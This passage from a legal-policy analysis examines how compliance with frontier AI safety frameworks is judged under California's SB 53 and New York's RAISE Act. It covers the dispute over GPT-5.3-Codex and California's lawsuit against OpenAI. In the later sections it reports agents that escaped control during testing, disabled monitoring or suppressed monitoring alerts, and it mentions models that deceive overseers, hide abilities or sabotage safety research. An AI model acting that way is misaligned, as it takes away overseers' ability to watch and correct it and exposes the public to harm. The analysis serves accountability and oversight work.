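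If the framework has changed, the assessor checks whether the company published the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Neither law defines "material". Moving a threshold or removing a safeguard would surely count, while correcting a spelling mistake would not. The 30-day period also leaves a gap. A company could change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 5 March and publish them on 31 March. The old text probably still applies to that release, because the laws require a company to follow its published framework, but neither law addresses this directly.

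Redactions may make some promises impossible to check. If a company has redacted the score at which a safeguard applies, an outsider can't tell whether a model reached it. The assessor should record the company's stated reason for the redaction and mark the promise "undetermined" instead of assuming the company broke it. The Attorney General could still seek the unredacted text, which the company has to keep.

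The good-faith defence applies only to the ban on misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misread its own promise might therefore escape liability for claiming to have kept it but still be liable for breaking it. Its honesty could reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

### Promises about other risks

A framework may contain promises that have little to do with mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers harmful manipulation, which the legal definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out. Both laws define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so it is unclear whether a state could penalise a company for breaking a promise about something else in the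 same document. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

On a narrow reading, only the protocols for catastrophic risk make up the legal framework, and anything else in the document is voluntary. This reading follows the definition closely and avoids punishing companies for promising more than the law requires. Such punishment could lead them to delete the extra promises.

On a broad reading, a company must keep every promise in its published framework. The duty to comply and the penalty clause refer to the framework as a whole, with no exception for promises that go further than the law requires. The ban on misleading statements also gives this reading some support. One part of the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, while another covers statements about compliance with the framework and doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which suggests that lawmakers left that limit out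 deliberately. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the definition of "framework" already includes the limit, so it applies wherever the word appears.

The table applies both readings to five hypothetical promises.

| Promise | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model that helps novices make nerve agents until safeguards are ready | Enforceable | Enforceable |
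| Block hackers who use a model but approve its every step | Enforceable if the same safeguard also limits unsupervised attacks | Enforceable |
| Tighten security if a model makes AI research five times faster | Arguable, because theft or loss of control of such a model could lead to catastrophic harm | Enforceable |
| Monitor for covert election campaigns | Not enforceable | Enforceable |
| Monitor for covert election campaigns, in a separate voluntary policy | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |

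The narrow reading seems to fit the definition better, but a court shouldn't apply it too strictly. Companies rarely build a safeguard against only one danger, and a filter that stops supervised hacking may also stop a criminal who would have left the model to work unattended. A court could sensibly ask whether the promise is part of how the company manages catastrophic risk, even if it also serves other purposes. California's rule of liberal construction gives the broad reading a better chance there than in New York.

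A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by publishing a separate document for the law, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The drawback for the public is that the company can then make its most ambitious promises in its other document, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't enforce.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent test of the duty to comply came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

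In the system card, OpenAI described the model as its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company. These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its overseers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

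OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In OpenAI's view, the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

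There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour has fewer chances to escape or sabotage anything than one that can work for days, so it makes sense to reserve the most demanding safeguards for the second model. But long-range autonomy, as a Research Category, has no threshold. OpenAI was therefore relying on a condition it hadn't defined precisely, and it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

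Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This argument seems the strongest. If a company's own interpretation always prevailed, the company could resolve any doubt in its favour after the fact, and the duty to comply would mean little. But if a court always adopted the strictest available reading, companies would write vaguer frameworks. A fair compromise would be to accept a company's reasonable interpretation only if the company had published it before acting on it.

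The dispute raises three legal questions. The first is whether OpenAI complied with its framework. A court could find that it hadn't if the court preferred the Midas Project's reading and OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale. The second is whether OpenAI misled the public by writing that it had activated "the associated safeguards". Its good-faith defence would apply only to that statement. The third is whether the system card modified the framework, which it may have done if the condition about autonomy was new. In that case OpenAI would have had to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, and a sentence in a system card might not meet that requirement.

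The disagreement over which promises are enforceable would hardly matter here, because safeguards against a model that deceives its developer help manage the risk of the model evading control and so fall within the framework on either reading. It is less certain which document is binding for conduct after May 2026, when OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. An assessor would first have to check whether that document contains the same promise.

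The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more of companies than choosing a safety plan and being honest about following it. That slightly understates the law, which also lists ten subjects the plan must cover.

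The same commitment came up again after the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could argue that it was testing the agents involved and had not deployed them. The commitment applies more clearly to a later disclosure. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI said agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

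### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The case overlaps with SB 53 but doesn't appear to have been brought under it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Neither its opening paragraphs nor the Associated Press report mentions SB 53.

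Bonta could still rely on a breach of SB 53 within the unfair competition claim, without making it a separate claim. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let plaintiffs use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful.

Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To prove a framework violation, he would have to show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. An internal rule about network access might not be, even if breaking it contributed directly to the break-in.

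Under the other laws, the state does not have to prove a connection to catastrophic risk. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and no threshold of 50 casualties applies. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

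Fines under SB 53 could be larger than the penalties Bonta is seeking. The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties sought in the complaint would total $400,000. A court could reach a much higher figure by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers who relied on a misleading statement.

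The suit also shows how hard it is, even for a state, to get evidence of compliance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

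Private groups have to sue under other laws because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". That argument concerns the quality of the companies' safeguards, so the outcome of the case would not show whether a company had kept to its framework.

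### When a company changes its own standard

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its automatic commitment to pause and relied more on the arguments in its Risk Reports. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether such an argument is convincing.

This change probably didn't breach SB 53 or trigger its 30-day rule, because the policy is voluntary and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. That might not hold if the compliance framework relied on the policy for a threshold or a safeguard, because changing the policy would then change the framework's requirements.

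Anthropic could have made a similar change in its compliance framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification and still covered the ten subjects. Neither law requires a new version to be as protective as the old one or gives an official the power to reject it.

Companies need some freedom to revise their thresholds. A law that froze a badly worded threshold, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons, would have forced the company to apply its strictest safeguards to the wrong models. Companies would also be reluctant to write a precise threshold if they could never correct it.

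A company might loosen a threshold just as a model is about to cross it, so the timing of a change is important evidence. If a company raises the score that triggers its cyber safeguards from 60% to 80% three days before releasing a model that scores 70%, the assessor should look closely at the justification. The change could be reasonable if a new study had shown that models scoring below 80% didn't help attackers, but it probably isn't if the company cites only "evolving best practice". A company that gave a false reason might also violate the ban on misleading statements, since the justification concerns how it manages catastrophic risk.

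Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise without a log of changes. The duty to publish a justification should help, but neither law sets a standard for how good the justification has to be.

### Grading the frameworks themselves

Compliance with a framework and the framework's quality need different tests. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, provide a test of quality in their study of twelve companies. They supported every score with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so that readers could check their judgement.

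Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The table compares that score with the median.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
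| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined figures suggest that companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything new, especially in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. If nobody independent of the people building a model checks whether the company is keeping its promises, it may not notice a violation until an outsider points it out.

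The low scores are less damning than they look because the researchers took their criteria from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They also scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how well the company carried it out, and they acknowledged that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The study dates from December 2025, so Anthropic's score applies to its policy before the rewrite.

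A high grade doesn't mean that a company is more likely to comply, and detailed promises are easier to break. A company that promises a named outside test 30 days before every release violates its framework if it tests only 20 days before one, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" testing. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act may therefore encourage vague frameworks, because they penalise broken promises more readily than weak ones. New York's demand for detail reduces this incentive somewhat. California's wording is looser, but its Attorney General could still try to argue that a very vague framework isn't a "compliant document".

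Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks they studied were better suited to helping developers improve their own risk management than to helping outsiders hold them accountable. They also noted that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The first court decision on an ambiguous promise could clarify this more than further grading would.

### Audits and official reviews

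Illinois will go further than California and New York by requiring independent compliance audits from 2028 under SB 315. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could answer questions that outsiders currently can't, such as whether OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company and with which safeguards. How useful the audits are will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, how much the auditor can see, and whether the public can read the results.

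California plans a registry of AI auditors, which could help companies and officials find qualified people. SB 53 doesn't require a company to hire an auditor. A company only has to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its mitigations, so it could presumably comply by saying that it rarely uses them. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about disclosures from safety employees. The report may show how often staff believe their companies are breaking the Act, though not which companies.

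In New York, a centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review frameworks and will independently evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems. It starts with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. The amended Act, as the New York State Senate printed it, requires companies to publish their frameworks but not to send them to DIGIT. DIGIT can consider rules that would require companies to send it their frameworks and to provide more information after an incident.

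DIGIT can't reject a framework or sue a company for violating one, but it must consider passing incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state's Attorney General, who can sue. If reviewers at Binghamton found that a company had released a model above its own threshold without the promised safeguards, the Attorney General could use that finding in court. But a company wouldn't violate its framework just by setting the threshold too high.
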